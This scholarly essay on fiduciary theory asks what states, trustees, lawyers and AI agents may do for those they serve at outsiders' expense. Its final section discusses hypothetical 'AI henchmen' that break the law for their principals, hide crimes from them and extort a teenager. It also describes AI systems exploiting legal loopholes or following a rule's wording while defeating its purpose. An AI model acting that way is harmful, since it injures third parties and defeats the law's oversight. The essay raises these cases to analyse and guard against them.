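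Criddle and Fox-Decent's fiduciary theory deals better than Nagel's view with the conqueror who announces that he doesn't rule in his subjects' name. On their theory, he admits that he has no legitimate authority over them, because a ruler has such authority only if he can claim to act for his subjects.

The theory, however, offers little guidance on how a government should treat people outside its power. It gives grounds for condemning a government that mistreats one prisoner, but much less guidance on a government whose aid cuts close a clinic in Malawi, because a donor does not govern the clinic's patients. The theory's scope also depends on what counts as being subject to power. In later work, Fox-Decent holds that a state must justify itself to every peaceful immigrant it turns away. If border control is an exercise of power over the people it keeps out, as Abizadeh argued against Blake,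 a government has less freedom to prefer its citizens than it first appears.

### Everyone the state affects

Benvenisti's theory covers more people because it depends on a state's effects, not on its power to govern. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares a sovereign in the past to the owner of a large estate behind rivers or deserts, and a sovereign today to the owner of a small flat in a packed tower with two hundred families. The flat's owner may decide how to live in it, but almost everything he does affects his neighbours.

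Benvenisti (2013) gives three grounds for the duty in *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate about that article. People cannot run their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape those lives without listening to them. All people have equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for its own people owes everyone else an explanation.

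He then asks only that states meet what he calls minimal obligations. They must take foreigners' interests into account when they make policy, give those affected a voice, and accommodate their interests when the state loses nothing by it. In a catastrophe they may also have to accept some loss. He thinks a state has these obligations whether or not other states do the same, and that several legal doctrines already include them, such as rights of passage through straits.

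Suppose Portugal is replacing a lighthouse and can build it on either of two headlands. Both would serve Portuguese ships equally well, but a light on the southern one would also guide Moroccan fishing boats past a reef. If the two sites cost the same, the duty requires Portugal to choose the southern one. If building there costs 10,000 euros more, Portugal may choose the northern one, even if Moroccan owners then lose five million euros' worth of boats, provided it has listened to them and considered their losses. But if Morocco offered to pay the 10,000 euros, the southern headland would cost Portugal nothing extra, and Portugal would have to agree. In effect, the duty forbids a state to refuse arrangements that leave its own people no worse off. Foreigners who can pay would therefore benefit more than those who cannot.

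Under Benvenisti's minimum, a government that has heard foreigners and considered their interests may still prefer a small gain for its citizens to a very large one for foreigners, except in catastrophes. A pandemic presumably counts as a catastrophe, so a country that had vaccinated everyone at high risk might have to share some of its remaining doses, but the rule doesn't specify how many.

This is much less than his reasons seem to support. If Moroccans have equal moral worth, it is hard to see why 10,000 euros should justify ignoring a loss five hundred times as large. Benvenisti stops there for practical reasons, since he does not want to impose heavy burdens before states have a fair way to share them and safeguards for their own citizens. His rule is best read as a minimum, so a government that follows it may still be favouring its citizens too much.

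McCrudden (2013), in the same *AJIL Symposium*, thinks Benvenisti's grounds are weak. Benvenisti describes states' ownership of territory as originating in a collective decision at the global level, and McCrudden replies that there is no good evidence of any such decision. Benvenisti could drop this historical claim, because a state that claims a territory asks everyone else to keep out, and that request needs a justification however the state acquired the land.

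McCrudden also doubts that the duties are minimal, since they apply to every decision that may harm an outsider. In 2013 British politicians were defying the European Court of Human Rights over votes for prisoners, and their example may have encouraged worse governments elsewhere to ignore the court. McCrudden wonders whether a duty to consider such effects would bind only legislators, or also judges and the writers of think-tank reports. Although the duty to accommodate is light, considering everyone affected could take a government a great deal of time.

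Foreigners may already have more say in other countries' policies than Benvenisti implies. Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013) points out that they influence American policy through lobbyists, their own governments and campaign groups. But a foreign car manufacturer can hire a lobbyist far more easily than a foreign coffee grower can.

### Loyalty to citizens and to humanity

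Fiduciary duties in private law usually require exclusive loyalty. Mégret (2018), in his *Preface* to a symposium on Criddle and Fox-Decent's book, doubts that a state can be exclusively loyal both to its own people and to the people of the world. A duty to give foreigners "due regard" does not settle how much regard they are due, or whose interests take priority when they conflict.

In *The Private Law State*, Davis (2018) writes that Criddle and Fox-Decent distinguish a state's first-order duties to its citizens from its second-order duties to humanity. A lawyer similarly serves her client but also has duties to the justice system. The comparison works well for limits on what a state may do for its citizens. Just as the lawyer may not lie to the judge to help her client, a government may not torture foreigners, however much safer its citizens would be. The comparison also suits Criddle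 and Fox-Decent's rule that a state attacking armed groups abroad must use the least harmful means available and do no more harm to civilians than the threat makes strictly necessary.

But the lawyer doesn't have to share her working hours with the other side. Suppose an earthquake strikes both banks of a border river and a government has one hospital ship. If the government is a fiduciary for all of humanity on the same terms as for its citizens, it must send the ship where it will do the most good and may not favour its citizens. If citizens come first, it may send the ship to its own bank, and its fiduciary duty to humanity requires little more than not wronging the people on the other bank. Both positions are coherent, and calling the government a fiduciary doesn't settle which is right.

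### Whether private law fits a state

Davis makes this point more broadly. He sees a trade-off between borrowing detailed rules from private law and borrowing only its general ideas. The detailed rules fit governments badly. American politicians who draw their own districts have a conflict of interest, much like company directors who do business with themselves, and some scholars want courts to treat them similarly. But directors serve an identifiable company, whereas it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a fiduciary for the people who voted for her, for everyone in the district or for the whole nation.

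General ideas about fiduciaries fit governments better, but they settle less about what governments owe foreigners. Company directors usually owe fiduciary duties to the shareholders, not to everyone the company affects, so a state could be a good fiduciary for its citizens alone. It could also resemble an owner, who may use her land for her own purposes and keep others off it. Davis concludes that Criddle and Fox-Decent get their duties to humanity from moral philosophy, not from fiduciary law.

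Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that they never meant to transplant private law into international law. They think both kinds of law respond to the same danger, that someone with power over another person will dominate or exploit her. This is a fair defence of the theory, but in making it they concede most of Davis's point. The fiduciary idea is useful for organising a state's duties to foreigners if we already accept that states must not dominate them. But calling the state a trustee doesn't give someone who thinks a state may act as an owner any argument against domination.

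*Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (2020), by Samuel Bray and Paul Miller, is a sharper attack, aimed at the claim that the United States Constitution imposes fiduciary duties on the President and other officials. (Paul Miller is a specialist in private law, not the philosopher of nationality.) They accuse the claim's supporters of reading Plato and Locke too literally and of misunderstanding how to identify a fiduciary relationship. According to a review in Jotwell, they also worry about anachronism, because much of modern fiduciary law dates from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Criddle and Fox-Decent do not rely on what eighteenth-century lawyers meant, so the historical objection does little to weaken their argument. But it weakens any attempt to derive a modern duty of loyalty directly from Locke's phrase about fiduciary power.

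### Trustees whom nobody can dismiss

In private law a beneficiary can usually take a bad trustee to court, and in Locke's theory the people can remove the legislature. Foreigners can do neither to a government that ignores them. McCrudden notes that no foreign or international court could enforce the duties that Benvenisti says states owe to foreigners, though these duties might count as political arguments and perhaps have some weight in the courts of the state making the decision.

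Fox-Decent and Criddle see some hope in states publicly justifying their actions. They cite an essay by Chimène Keitner, who shows that states felt obliged to explain themselves after using force in Kosovo, Iraq, Crimea and Syria. Leib and Galoob (2016), in *Fiduciary Political Theory*, deny that international relations have a rigorous culture of justification. Crimea supports their view, since Russia gave its reasons and kept the territory.

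Colonial history shows what can happen when trustees answer to nobody. The 1885 Conference of Berlin formalised the division of African land among European states, which declared their concern for the "moral and material well-being of the indigenous populations". After the First World War, the League of Nations used trusteeship to justify a new form of colonial rule. Davis writes that colonial states in North America and elsewhere claimed Indigenous land as trustees with a mission to civilise its owners, and on that basis denied them property rights and self-government. Benvenisti cites the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice, who argues that humanitarian trusteeship served the empires' economic interests.

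These rulers decided that other peoples needed a trustee, appointed themselves, defined what was good for their wards and judged their own performance. An honest official could have made the arrangement less cruel, but his wards would still have had no way to end it.

Mégret imagines people asking such a ruler, "Who asked you to have fiduciary duties towards me?" He points out that a theory of fiduciary duties can also give power to a state that is eager to look after others. Many Catalans who want independence would not be satisfied to learn that Madrid governs them conscientiously.

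Criddle and Fox-Decent's best answer is the prohibition on unilateralism, under which a benevolent governor who might pass the fiduciary criterion still has no right to impose himself. They accept that a state that took power by conquest or colonial annexation may lack legitimacy even if it now treats its subjects well. Davis thinks this doesn't go far enough for Indigenous peoples who want to make their own laws, not merely have the state make laws on their behalf.

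Benvenisti keeps the word "trustee" because of its history. He argues that we have reason to suspect trustees, so they must prove that they are serving us. He also says that his theory gives foreigners a say in a powerful state's decisions without giving that state a licence to intervene in theirs. This makes it safer than the colonial version, because a Moroccan fisherman can say for himself what he needs from a lighthouse. But he cannot vote the Portuguese government out, so it may listen to him and still choose the other headland if the better one costs 10,000 euros more.

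## What a representative may do for those it serves at others' expense

Private trustees and agents often must choose between serving one person and being fair or kind to another. Courts have decided such cases for centuries, so the rules are more exact than any that lawyers have worked out for governments. Judges require great loyalty from representatives but do not accept it as an excuse for breaking the law. Philosophers have also asked whether acting for another person can make it right to do things that would be wrong if that person did them herself.

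### Loyalty and care

Agents and trustees both owe loyalty to the people they serve. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott divides an agent's loyalty into four duties. An agent may not take benefits from outsiders for doing his job, deal with his principal on behalf of the other side, compete with her, or use her property or secrets for his own or anyone else's purposes. A house seller's agent who accepts 1,000 euros from a buyer to recommend his offer is disloyal even if that offer is the best one. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, the principal may consent to such conduct only if the agent has dealt with her fairly and told her the facts that would affect her judgement.

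Care is a separate duty, since a faithful trustee may still leave the money in a failing bank. An agent must be as careful and competent as agents in similar circumstances normally are. In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown cites an 1883 English decision in which the court compared a trustee with a prudent man of business managing similar affairs of his own. Courts expect more of professionals than of a relative who has agreed to help.

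An agent owes none of these duties to the people on the other side of a deal. A man bidding at an auction for a client need not tell rival bidders how high he is prepared to go. But outsiders have some protection. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law deals with the outsider as well as the principal and the agent. If courts always favoured principals, a principal could keep the good contracts her agent made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with agents.

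Suppose a gallery owner puts an assistant in charge of sales and privately tells him never to sell a certain painting for less than 5,000 euros. The assistant sells it for 4,500 to a customer who has no reason to suspect the limit. The customer keeps the painting, and the assistant may have to make up the owner's loss. The law makes the owner and assistant bear the loss, rather than the customer, because they chose to work together.

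### Unlawful instructions

Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to follow all his principal's lawful instructions, but not unlawful ones. According to *Law-Following AI*, an article that proposes similar limits for AI systems, courts will not enforce a contract in which an agent promises to do something unlawful, and an agent who breaks the law cannot escape liability by pointing to his orders. Trustees must likewise ignore unlawful terms, such as an instruction in a will to spend part of the income on bribing planning officials.

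Under Section 7.01, an agent who injures an outsider by committing a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud, is liable to that person even when acting for someone else. Business Law Today gives the example of a person who carelessly causes a car accident while driving for a company. The driver is liable to the injured person whether or not the company is also liable. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), a page of teaching notes, calls this the easy part of the subject. An employer is usually also liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, so the victim can sue the employer as well as the driver.

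The same limit applies when breaking the law would be profitable. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders of Massey Energy, the mine's owner, accused its directors of letting managers flout safety law for profit, and tried to stop the company's sale to a competitor. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), the Delaware judge Leo Strine refused to stop the sale, but wrote that a director who knowingly causes a Delaware company to seek profit by breaking the law is not being loyal to it.

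Suppose proper ventilation would cost a mining company 10 million dollars, while the fines and compensation for going without it would probably come to 4 million. A director who leaves it out expects to save the company 6 million, but on Strine's view he has still been disloyal to it. *Law-Following AI* discusses the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who sees the law only as a list of penalties to predict and avoid. Such a man would regard the 6 million as a good result, but a company director is not allowed to think that way on the company's behalf.

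This rule gives outsiders only indirect help. The directors owe the duty to the company, so the miners' families could not have sued for disloyalty. The rule also covers only what legislators have forbidden. If the mine were in a country with no rules on ventilation, the director who left ventilation out would need some other reason to think he had done wrong.

### A higher bid after a handshake

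Loyalty can require a representative to do a good deal that is unpleasant but lawful. In *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), trustees had agreed to sell some property but had not signed a binding contract when a better offer arrived. They felt bound in honour to the first buyer, but Mr Justice Wynn-Parry ruled that they had to consider and explore the new offer. He thought a private owner could keep to her bargain when somebody offered more, and that it did her credit, but that trustees have an overriding duty to get the best price they can for the beneficiaries.

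He thought they need not always take the highest bid and could prefer a certain sale to an uncertain one, citing the proverb about a bird in the hand. Brown adds that the higher bidder might be in financial difficulty or might harm the trust's reputation. These are all reasons to think the lower bid would be better for the trust, whereas the first buyer's disappointment gives no reason to think so.

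*Cowan v Scargill and Others* (1984) concerned the mineworkers' pension scheme. The trustees appointed by the miners' union, half of the total, refused to approve more investment abroad or any investment in energy companies that competed with coal. Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them. He said trustees must obey the law but otherwise put their beneficiaries first, which in a pension scheme normally means getting the best return. A trustee who objects to tobacco or armaments may keep them out of his own savings, but he may not refuse them for the trust because of his own views if they would be better for the beneficiaries. Citing *Buttle v Saunders*, Megarry added that trustees may even have to act dishonourably, though not illegally, if the beneficiaries' interests require it.

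In a parliamentary question, the retired judge Lord Denning complained that the 1950 decision required trustees to "gazump", which means to drop a buyer for a higher offer after agreeing a price (Hansard, 1989). He thought the decision should apply only to trusts that exist to provide financial benefits. The government replied that, in the Charity Commissioners' view, charity trustees have the same duty.

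An owner may also drop a buyer before the contract is binding, or buy tobacco shares, so these decisions give trustees no extra power. But a trustee lacks the owner's freedom to be generous. That freedom matters because most people do not use all their legal rights. They let a neighbour off a small debt, or sell to the family who loved the house. A representative who must get the best result has to use rights that the person he represents might have been ashamed to use.

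Beneficiaries can sometimes prevent this by agreeing to accept less. Megarry allowed that they might want a benefit other than money, though he thought such cases would be rare. But many beneficiaries are children or haven't been born yet, so they cannot agree.

### Charities that exclude investments

Charity trustees have somewhat more freedom. In *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022), the trustees of two charities that worked to protect the environment and help people in need asked the High Court to approve a new investment policy. The policy would avoid investments that were out of line with the Paris climate agreement, even if the charities earned less as a result. It would rule out more than half of all publicly traded companies.

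In an earlier case, brought by the Bishop of Oxford over church investments in South Africa, a judge had said that trustees normally serve a charity best by seeking the highest prudent return. He accepted that a cancer charity could avoid tobacco shares, but said trustees should not use investments to make moral statements at the charity's expense. He had in mind exclusions that would cost the charity little, whereas the climate policy might cost a good deal.

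Mr Justice Michael Green accepted the policy. According to his summary of the law, reproduced in the Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case*, trustees who reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with the charity's purposes may exclude it after weighing how likely and how serious the conflict is against the likely financial cost. They may also consider whether they would lose donors or damage the charity's reputation. They must be careful about excluding investments on purely moral grounds, because the charity's supporters may legitimately disagree about those. The Charity Commission thought the judgment clarified the existing law, but *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a commentary on the judgment, concludes that trustees have more discretion than lawyers had supposed.

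The decision lets trustees consider harm to outsiders only indirectly, so the same harm can carry different legal weight depending on whose money they manage. Suppose a coal company's emissions help to flood a farmer's land in Bangladesh. Trustees of an environmental charity may count this against holding the company's shares because preventing such damage is the charity's purpose. A museum would have less reason to exclude the shares, unless its visitors and donors objected. The High Court cited a test, approved by Supreme Court judges, that lets pension trustees act on non-financial grounds only if doing so poses no significant risk of financial harm to the scheme and they have good reason to think its members would agree.

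A representative must not harm outsiders unlawfully, but the law gives it little room to avoid, out of concern for them, harming them in lawful ways. This does not settle whether lawful harm is morally acceptable.

### Harm that nobody seems to have done

Oddly, the buyers in the handshake case can lose out even when the trustee and the beneficiary are both decent people. Suppose a trustee has agreed to sell a cottage to a young couple for £200,000, and a developer then offers £210,000. If either the trustee or the beneficiary had owned the cottage and agreed to the sale, they would have kept their word. But the beneficiary never gave her word, and the trustee is not free to keep his, so the couple lose the cottage.

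Pogge discussed problems of this kind in "Loopholes in Moralities" (1992). A morality has a loophole, in his sense, if it gives people who follow it an incentive to arrange their affairs so that something happens that is regrettable by the morality's own standards. In outline, one of his cases involves the owners of an apartment building who think it would be wrong for them to drive out elderly tenants to make more money, but also that a professional should pursue a client's interests single-mindedly. So they put the building in the hands of a professional, who drives the tenants out. The owners say that they did not drive anyone out, and the professional says that he was doing his job.

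Another of his cases is South Africa's homelands policy. The apartheid government assigned millions of black South Africans to supposedly independent states inside the country's borders so that it could treat them as foreigners. If a state owes foreigners much less than it owes citizens, it has a reason to turn citizens it does not want into foreigners.

Pogge's remedy is, roughly, that no special arrangement may reduce the basic protection people owe to everyone else, a limit he later set on nationality. This would have stopped the white government from benefiting from its new map. It would also stop the owners and their professional from escaping a duty by passing it back and forth.

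Arrangements often rightly leave us doing less for outsiders, without taking away anything they had a claim to. A woman who has a baby sees less of her friends, but they never had a claim to all her evenings. A doctor who joins a hospital stops treating her old private patients, but they lose nothing they were entitled to if another doctor takes them on. The elderly tenants, however, had a claim not to be driven out for profit, and after the owners appointed a professional, they seemed to have no one to hold to it. Pogge's remedy deals with that kind of loss, and it leaves people free to spend their time and money on those closest to them.

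### Partisan lawyers

The best-known defence of single-minded loyalty is the one given for lawyers. A barrister may cross-examine a truthful but nervous witness in a way that makes her look unreliable, which would be cruel outside court. The usual justification is a division of labour, in which each side's lawyer presents the strongest case for that side and a judge or jury decides. If this procedure gets better results than one in which every lawyer decides for himself who deserves to win, then a lawyer contributes to those results by working only for his client. Like the doctors in Goodin's hospital, he need not look after other people's interests, because someone else is doing so.

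Richard Wasserstrom examined this defence in "Lawyers as Professionals" (1975). He found it strongest in criminal cases, where the accused faces the power of the state and may lose his liberty. He was much more doubtful about the rest of a lawyer's work, such as drafting a will for a man who wants to disinherit his children because they opposed the Vietnam war. No lawyer speaks for the children when their father signs, and nobody judges whether he is being fair.

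Even in court, this defence of partiality works only if everyone has a lawyer. Suppose a landlord's lawyer notices that a tenant has filed her reply a day late, and asks the judge to evict her without a hearing. A lawyer for the tenant would probably have filed it on time or known how to ask for an extension. If she has no lawyer, the landlord's lawyer cannot say that somebody else is looking after her, just as Goodin's doctor could not say this to a patient who gets 20 minutes of care.

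The landlord's lawyer might reply that helping the poor get lawyers is the government's job, and that his client should not get worse service because the government has failed to do it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks he should refuse the case or quietly lose it. But it does not show that he may profit from mistakes that only a person without a lawyer would make, because his justification depended on a fair contest and he knows this one is unfair.

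"Everyone" must also include people outside the courtroom. Suppose a customer's brakes fail, and the car maker pays her to settle her case and say nothing about the fault. Both sides have excellent lawyers and are satisfied with the agreement. But the next driver whose brakes fail had more at stake in it than either of them, and no lawyer represented him.

### What a role can and cannot change

Arthur Applbaum argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that giving an act a professional description does not make the ordinary description false. He begins with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who beheaded people for the king, then beheaded the king for the Revolution, and later beheaded many of the revolutionaries. Sanson could have said that he carried out sentences rather than killed people, much as a lawyer may say that he represents clients rather than deceives juries. But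 Sanson carried out those sentences by killing people.

On Applbaum's view, a person who suffers harm can demand a justification that applies to her, and "this is my job" is not one. A better answer might be that she agreed to take part, or that she benefits from a fair practice that sometimes goes against her. A boxer may punch his opponent because the opponent agreed to the match. If he punched a spectator, he could not justify it by saying that boxing is his job.

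Nagel was more willing to let roles make a difference. He wrote "Ruthlessness in Public Life" (1978) with the Vietnam war in mind, and he distrusted officials' common feeling that what they do in office is not quite their own doing. Still, he denied that private morality simply carries over to public institutions. A poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint commits robbery, but Nagel thinks the government can legitimately tax the rich man's salary, under threat of prison, to pay for the poor man's health care. He thinks this is because the government acts through impersonal institutions, which must be more impartial than private people and can give more weight to overall results.

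The example shows that a government may do some things that no citizen could authorise, since no citizen has a right to tax the others. But the reasons that justify taxation apply to people who live under the government. It can tell the rich man that the same law protects his property, that everyone with his income pays the same, and that he can vote to change it. It could not say any of this to a wealthy Norwegian in Oslo if it sent agents to take his money for its own hospitals. Public authority creates new permissions over the people subject to it, but Nagel's example gives no reason to extend them to foreigners who are not subject to it.

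### The principle of derived permission

This suggests a principle for anyone who acts on another person's behalf when public authority is not involved. The representative may do to outsiders only what that person may do to them herself, and only within the authority she has given.

Suppose a father with a broken leg sees his daughter drowning on one side of a bay and two strangers drowning on the other. Many people think that if he could swim, he would be permitted to save his daughter first. He can't, but he had already hired a swimmer to look after her. A swimmer who knew none of them should presumably save the two strangers, but the hired swimmer may plausibly save the girl instead. His role gives him a permission that he would otherwise lack, but it does not permit him to do anything that the father may not do. For example, neither of them may hold one of the strangers under water to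 use him as a float.

Some people will doubt that even the first permission transfers to a representative. Perhaps the father may save his daughter first because he loves her, and the hired swimmer does not have that reason. If they are right, a representative sometimes has to do less for a person than she could do for herself. The principle allows for this, because it sets only a maximum on what a representative may do.

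Authority matters because people can claim to act for others who never appointed them. DeMott describes a 2013 case in which the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined to. The Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not the state's agents, since they owed it no fiduciary duties and the state did not control them. Similarly, a man who spreads damaging stories about my business rival without my knowledge cannot justify doing so by appealing to what I am permitted to say about her.

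The principle of derived permission has some parallels in law. DeMott calls an agent an extension of his principal's legal personality, and the American Law Institute makes a person's capacity to act through an agent depend on whether she could have acted in person. In England, a trustee may make any investment that he could make if he owned the trust's assets. These rules limit representatives to what the owner or principal has a legal right to do, whereas the principle limits them to what is morally permissible, which is often less.

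This bears on Megarry's remark about dishonourable trustees. If it would be wrong for the owner of the cottage to break her word to the couple, nobody could do it on her behalf. But it was the trustee who gave his word, about property that was not his to be generous with. The couple may have a fair complaint against him for letting them rely on it, especially if they have paid for a survey. He could have avoided this by telling them at the start that he would have to consider any better offer until the contract was signed, and he could then have taken the developer's money without acting dishonourably.

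### A tax adviser, a negotiator and a soldier

Both the principle and the law require a tax adviser to refuse to help a client hide income. Lawful tax avoidance is harder to judge. Suppose a company could cut its tax bill by moving its profits to a subsidiary that is only a letterbox on a low-tax island. The adviser may help if the company may do it, but someone who accepts Sangiovanni's argument will say that the company owes a fair return to the people who maintain the roads and courts it depends on. If so, the company does wrong by moving its profits, and the adviser does wrong by helping. Being paid to help does not change that, and the company cannot excuse itself by saying it took professional advice.

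Now suppose the adviser has 300 small clients and saves each of them 20,000 euros a year. No single client makes a noticeable difference to public services, so perhaps each may take the saving. But together the savings cost the treasury 6 million euros a year, enough to run several clinics. The adviser, unlike any of her clients, knows the total and brings it about. It seems wrong for her to treat 300 small permissions as one large one. Representatives who act for many people therefore need to consider the combined effect of their work, as well as what each client may do alone.

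A negotiator's duties are clearer when he acts for one party. Suppose a fishing company hires a man to buy fishing rights from a coastal village. The company may keep its highest price secret, so he may too. It may not lie to the villagers that the fish are nearly gone, so neither may he, and if he does, he is personally answerable for the fraud. He may bargain hard, but if nobody in the village can read the contract, he may not slip in a clause they would have rejected. Doing this to a blind man would be cheating him, even if the buyer hired someone else to do it.

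Governments' negotiators face the adviser's problem on a larger scale. Any citizen may stop buying a poor country's coffee. But a government that threatens to stop all such purchases unless the country signs a bad treaty is using a power no citizen has, and it could ruin people whom no single shopper could have harmed. The citizens' right to stop buying therefore doesn't give the government a right to make the threat. A negotiator may still try to get the better deal for his own side, but he needs a separate justification for the threat, such as that the other government has broken its promises.

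Soldiers are the hardest test, because armies act on a scale that no private person could justify. A person may use force, deadly if necessary, to defend herself or somebody else against an unjust attack, so citizens under attack may ask soldiers to defend them. Citizens may not kill people to get an oilfield, so they cannot authorise soldiers to do it either. Jeff McMahan, the critic of Miller's view of nationality, defended a similar conclusion in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong when they kill enemy soldiers who are justly defending themselves, even if they obey all the rules about how to fight.

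According to *Law-Following AI*, American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the President. An order to shoot prisoners is the standard example. But international law doesn't treat an ordinary soldier as a criminal merely because his country started the war. There are good reasons for this. A conscript often cannot find out whether the war is just, and his officers may imprison him if he refuses to fight. If he were going to be punished just for fighting, he would also have less reason to spare prisoners.

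These are reasons to excuse him or not to prosecute him, but they do not show that he may do what he did. The argument that soldiers may attack each other because both sides accept the same rules, as boxers do, might hold for two volunteer armies that wanted to fight. It is hard to apply to a farmer who joined the army last week because foreign tanks were on his road.

The principle often allows a soldier to put his own people first. If a village at home and a village across the border are both under attack, he may defend the one at home, because its people may defend themselves before helping their neighbours. But if the enemy will spare the home village only if the soldier shells the other one, he may not do it, because the people he is protecting may not kill their neighbours to save themselves.

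## AI systems that serve particular people, companies or states

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a multi-step task, such as booking a holiday, with little supervision. It usually works for a particular person or organisation, such as a shopper, a company or a ministry. If it acts as their representative, it makes sense to start with the limits on human representatives, who may favour a client only within the law and only by doing what the client is allowed to do.

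Lawyers and computer scientists who compare AI systems to fiduciaries have mostly worried that the systems will betray their users.

### Loyalty to the user

Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in 2025, buys goods from other firms' websites for people using Amazon's app. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, point out that Amazon gains by keeping shoppers in the app and could steer them towards its advertisers, while shoppers cannot see how the agent weighs its options. They want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the firms that develop or deploy such agents. A house seller's agent may not secretly take money from a buyer, but *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that an AI agent seems free to gain benefits in secret.

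Not every chatbot should carry fiduciary duties. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) says he thinks an older proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries failed because a platform has no defined purpose and its users do not really delegate anything to it. A system that a company sells as a therapist or financial adviser is different. To decide whether a system carries these duties, he thinks a court should look at how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation, and how far users rely on it. If a garden centre's chatbot told customers that it was a nurse, and some of them followed its advice about their medicines, the garden centre might owe them duties it never meant to take on. Marks would not let it avoid those duties through its terms of service.

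Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a designer might build loyalty into a system. She first identifies the context, such as medicine or investment, because nobody is a fiduciary in every part of life. She then identifies the principals, works out their best interests, and decides how to combine those interests when they conflict. Finally, she makes the system serve the combined interests and checks that it is as prudent as the context requires. A medical system might serve its patients' best interests in this way but simply obey the staff operating it, since they are not its principals.

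Suppose the designer is building a system to help landlords set rents. The context is property management, the principals are the landlords, and their interest is steady income. She can complete every step without considering the tenants, unless the law or the norms of the trade require it. Benthall and Shekman come closest to addressing this problem in a footnote about privacy. Data about one person can reveal things about another, and they suggest that a designer could allow for this when she weighs interests.

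Other writers mention outsiders without saying how much weight their interests should get. In the draft *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, Boine (2023) wanted a duty of loyalty to serve users "as well as the interest of society at large", which leaves open what happens when the two conflict. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) thinks it matters whether a harm falls only on the user or also on others, but leaves the weighing to be decided case by case.

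These proposals would protect users from companies but can leave outsiders worse off. A perfectly loyal shopping agent will press a struggling bookseller for the lowest price she can bear, which the shopper might be embarrassed to do in person.

### Whether an AI could be a trustee

Genasci Smith and colleagues, Marks, and Erickson all place the duty on companies, though Erickson also calls the agents themselves fiduciaries. Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) goes further and proposes assigning fiduciary responsibilities to the AI systems, including any that sit on company boards.

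Brown argues that an AI system cannot be a trustee under English law, because a trustee must be able to bear legal responsibility and an AI system is not a legal person. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees delegate some of their work, but only to legal persons. So an AI system may keep the accounts and search for investments, but it may not exercise the trustee's discretion. If it recommends a company in which the trustee owns shares, and nobody notices the conflict of interest, the trustee is still answerable.

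Brown also thinks that trusteeship needs a kind of judgement that AI lacks. One of his examples is a 1987 case about a trust that held nearly all the shares in a hotel company, worth about £3 million. One beneficiary was entitled to 46 eightieths of the shares and asked for them, while five others shared the remaining 34. His 57.5 per cent would have given him control of the company, and buyers pay extra for control. If his block could have sold for £2.1 million, for instance, the others' shares would have been worth £900,000 instead of 34 eightieths of the total, £1.275 million. The court had all the shares sold on the open market instead, so that everyone received a proportionate amount.

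This argument is weaker than the one from legal responsibility. A capable AI system could probably notice the extra value of a controlling block, which is a standard point in finance. But a court can make a human trustee pay for getting such a decision wrong, and there is no point in ordering a program to pay.

Outsiders have a similar interest in having somebody to sue. If a program is driving a company's car and injures a pedestrian, she has no driver to sue, only the company or perhaps the firm that made the program. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) considers AI systems as company managers. He thinks the systems would need legal personhood, and that the owners would have a reason to monitor them if the owners could themselves be liable to third parties. Personhood without the owners' liability would be bad for the pedestrian, because the company could tell her to sue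 a manager that owned nothing.

### Law as the limit on loyalty

*Law-Following AI* deals with outsiders more directly. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that developers build agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves the principal. A henchman may still obey most laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

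An AI henchman could be more dangerous than a human one. It would not betray its principal for a lighter sentence, its owners might be able to erase its memory, and it could hide its crimes even from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. In one case the article imagines, criminals place an agent in an online chat group and tell it to extort money from members who have recently become rich. It picks a 16-year-old boy whose $1,000 of cryptocurrency has risen to more than $100,000.

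Human agents have some respect for the law and some fear of punishment, but an AI agent may have neither unless someone builds it in. "Law-Following AI" therefore proposes regulating how AI agents are designed as well as punishing violations afterwards. It doesn't require them to obey every law, since laws against murder matter more than laws against jaywalking, and it leaves open which laws should be on the list.

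This proposal would give outsiders much of what agency law gives them, but it shares that law's main defect of letting a representative harm people lawfully. AI could make this worse by being good at finding lawful ways to do harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system given all the world's financial information and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally", would produce all sorts of novel hacks, some of which no human would understand. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that a system might follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, and that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale.

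For example, suppose a city lets drivers appeal against parking fines for free. Its officers have 10,000 hours a year for this, each appeal takes an hour, and normally 6,000 drivers appeal. Then a cheap AI service files an appeal for all 40,000 drivers who were fined. Every driver was legally entitled to appeal, but the office now needs four years to handle one year's appeals, and people with good cases must wait with everybody else. Like the tax adviser with 300 clients, the service is responsible for a combined effect that no single client causes.

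### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published documents that describe how their models should treat people they are not working for. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude takes instructions from its "principals", namely Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information rather than orders, much as a seller's agent need not obey the buyer.

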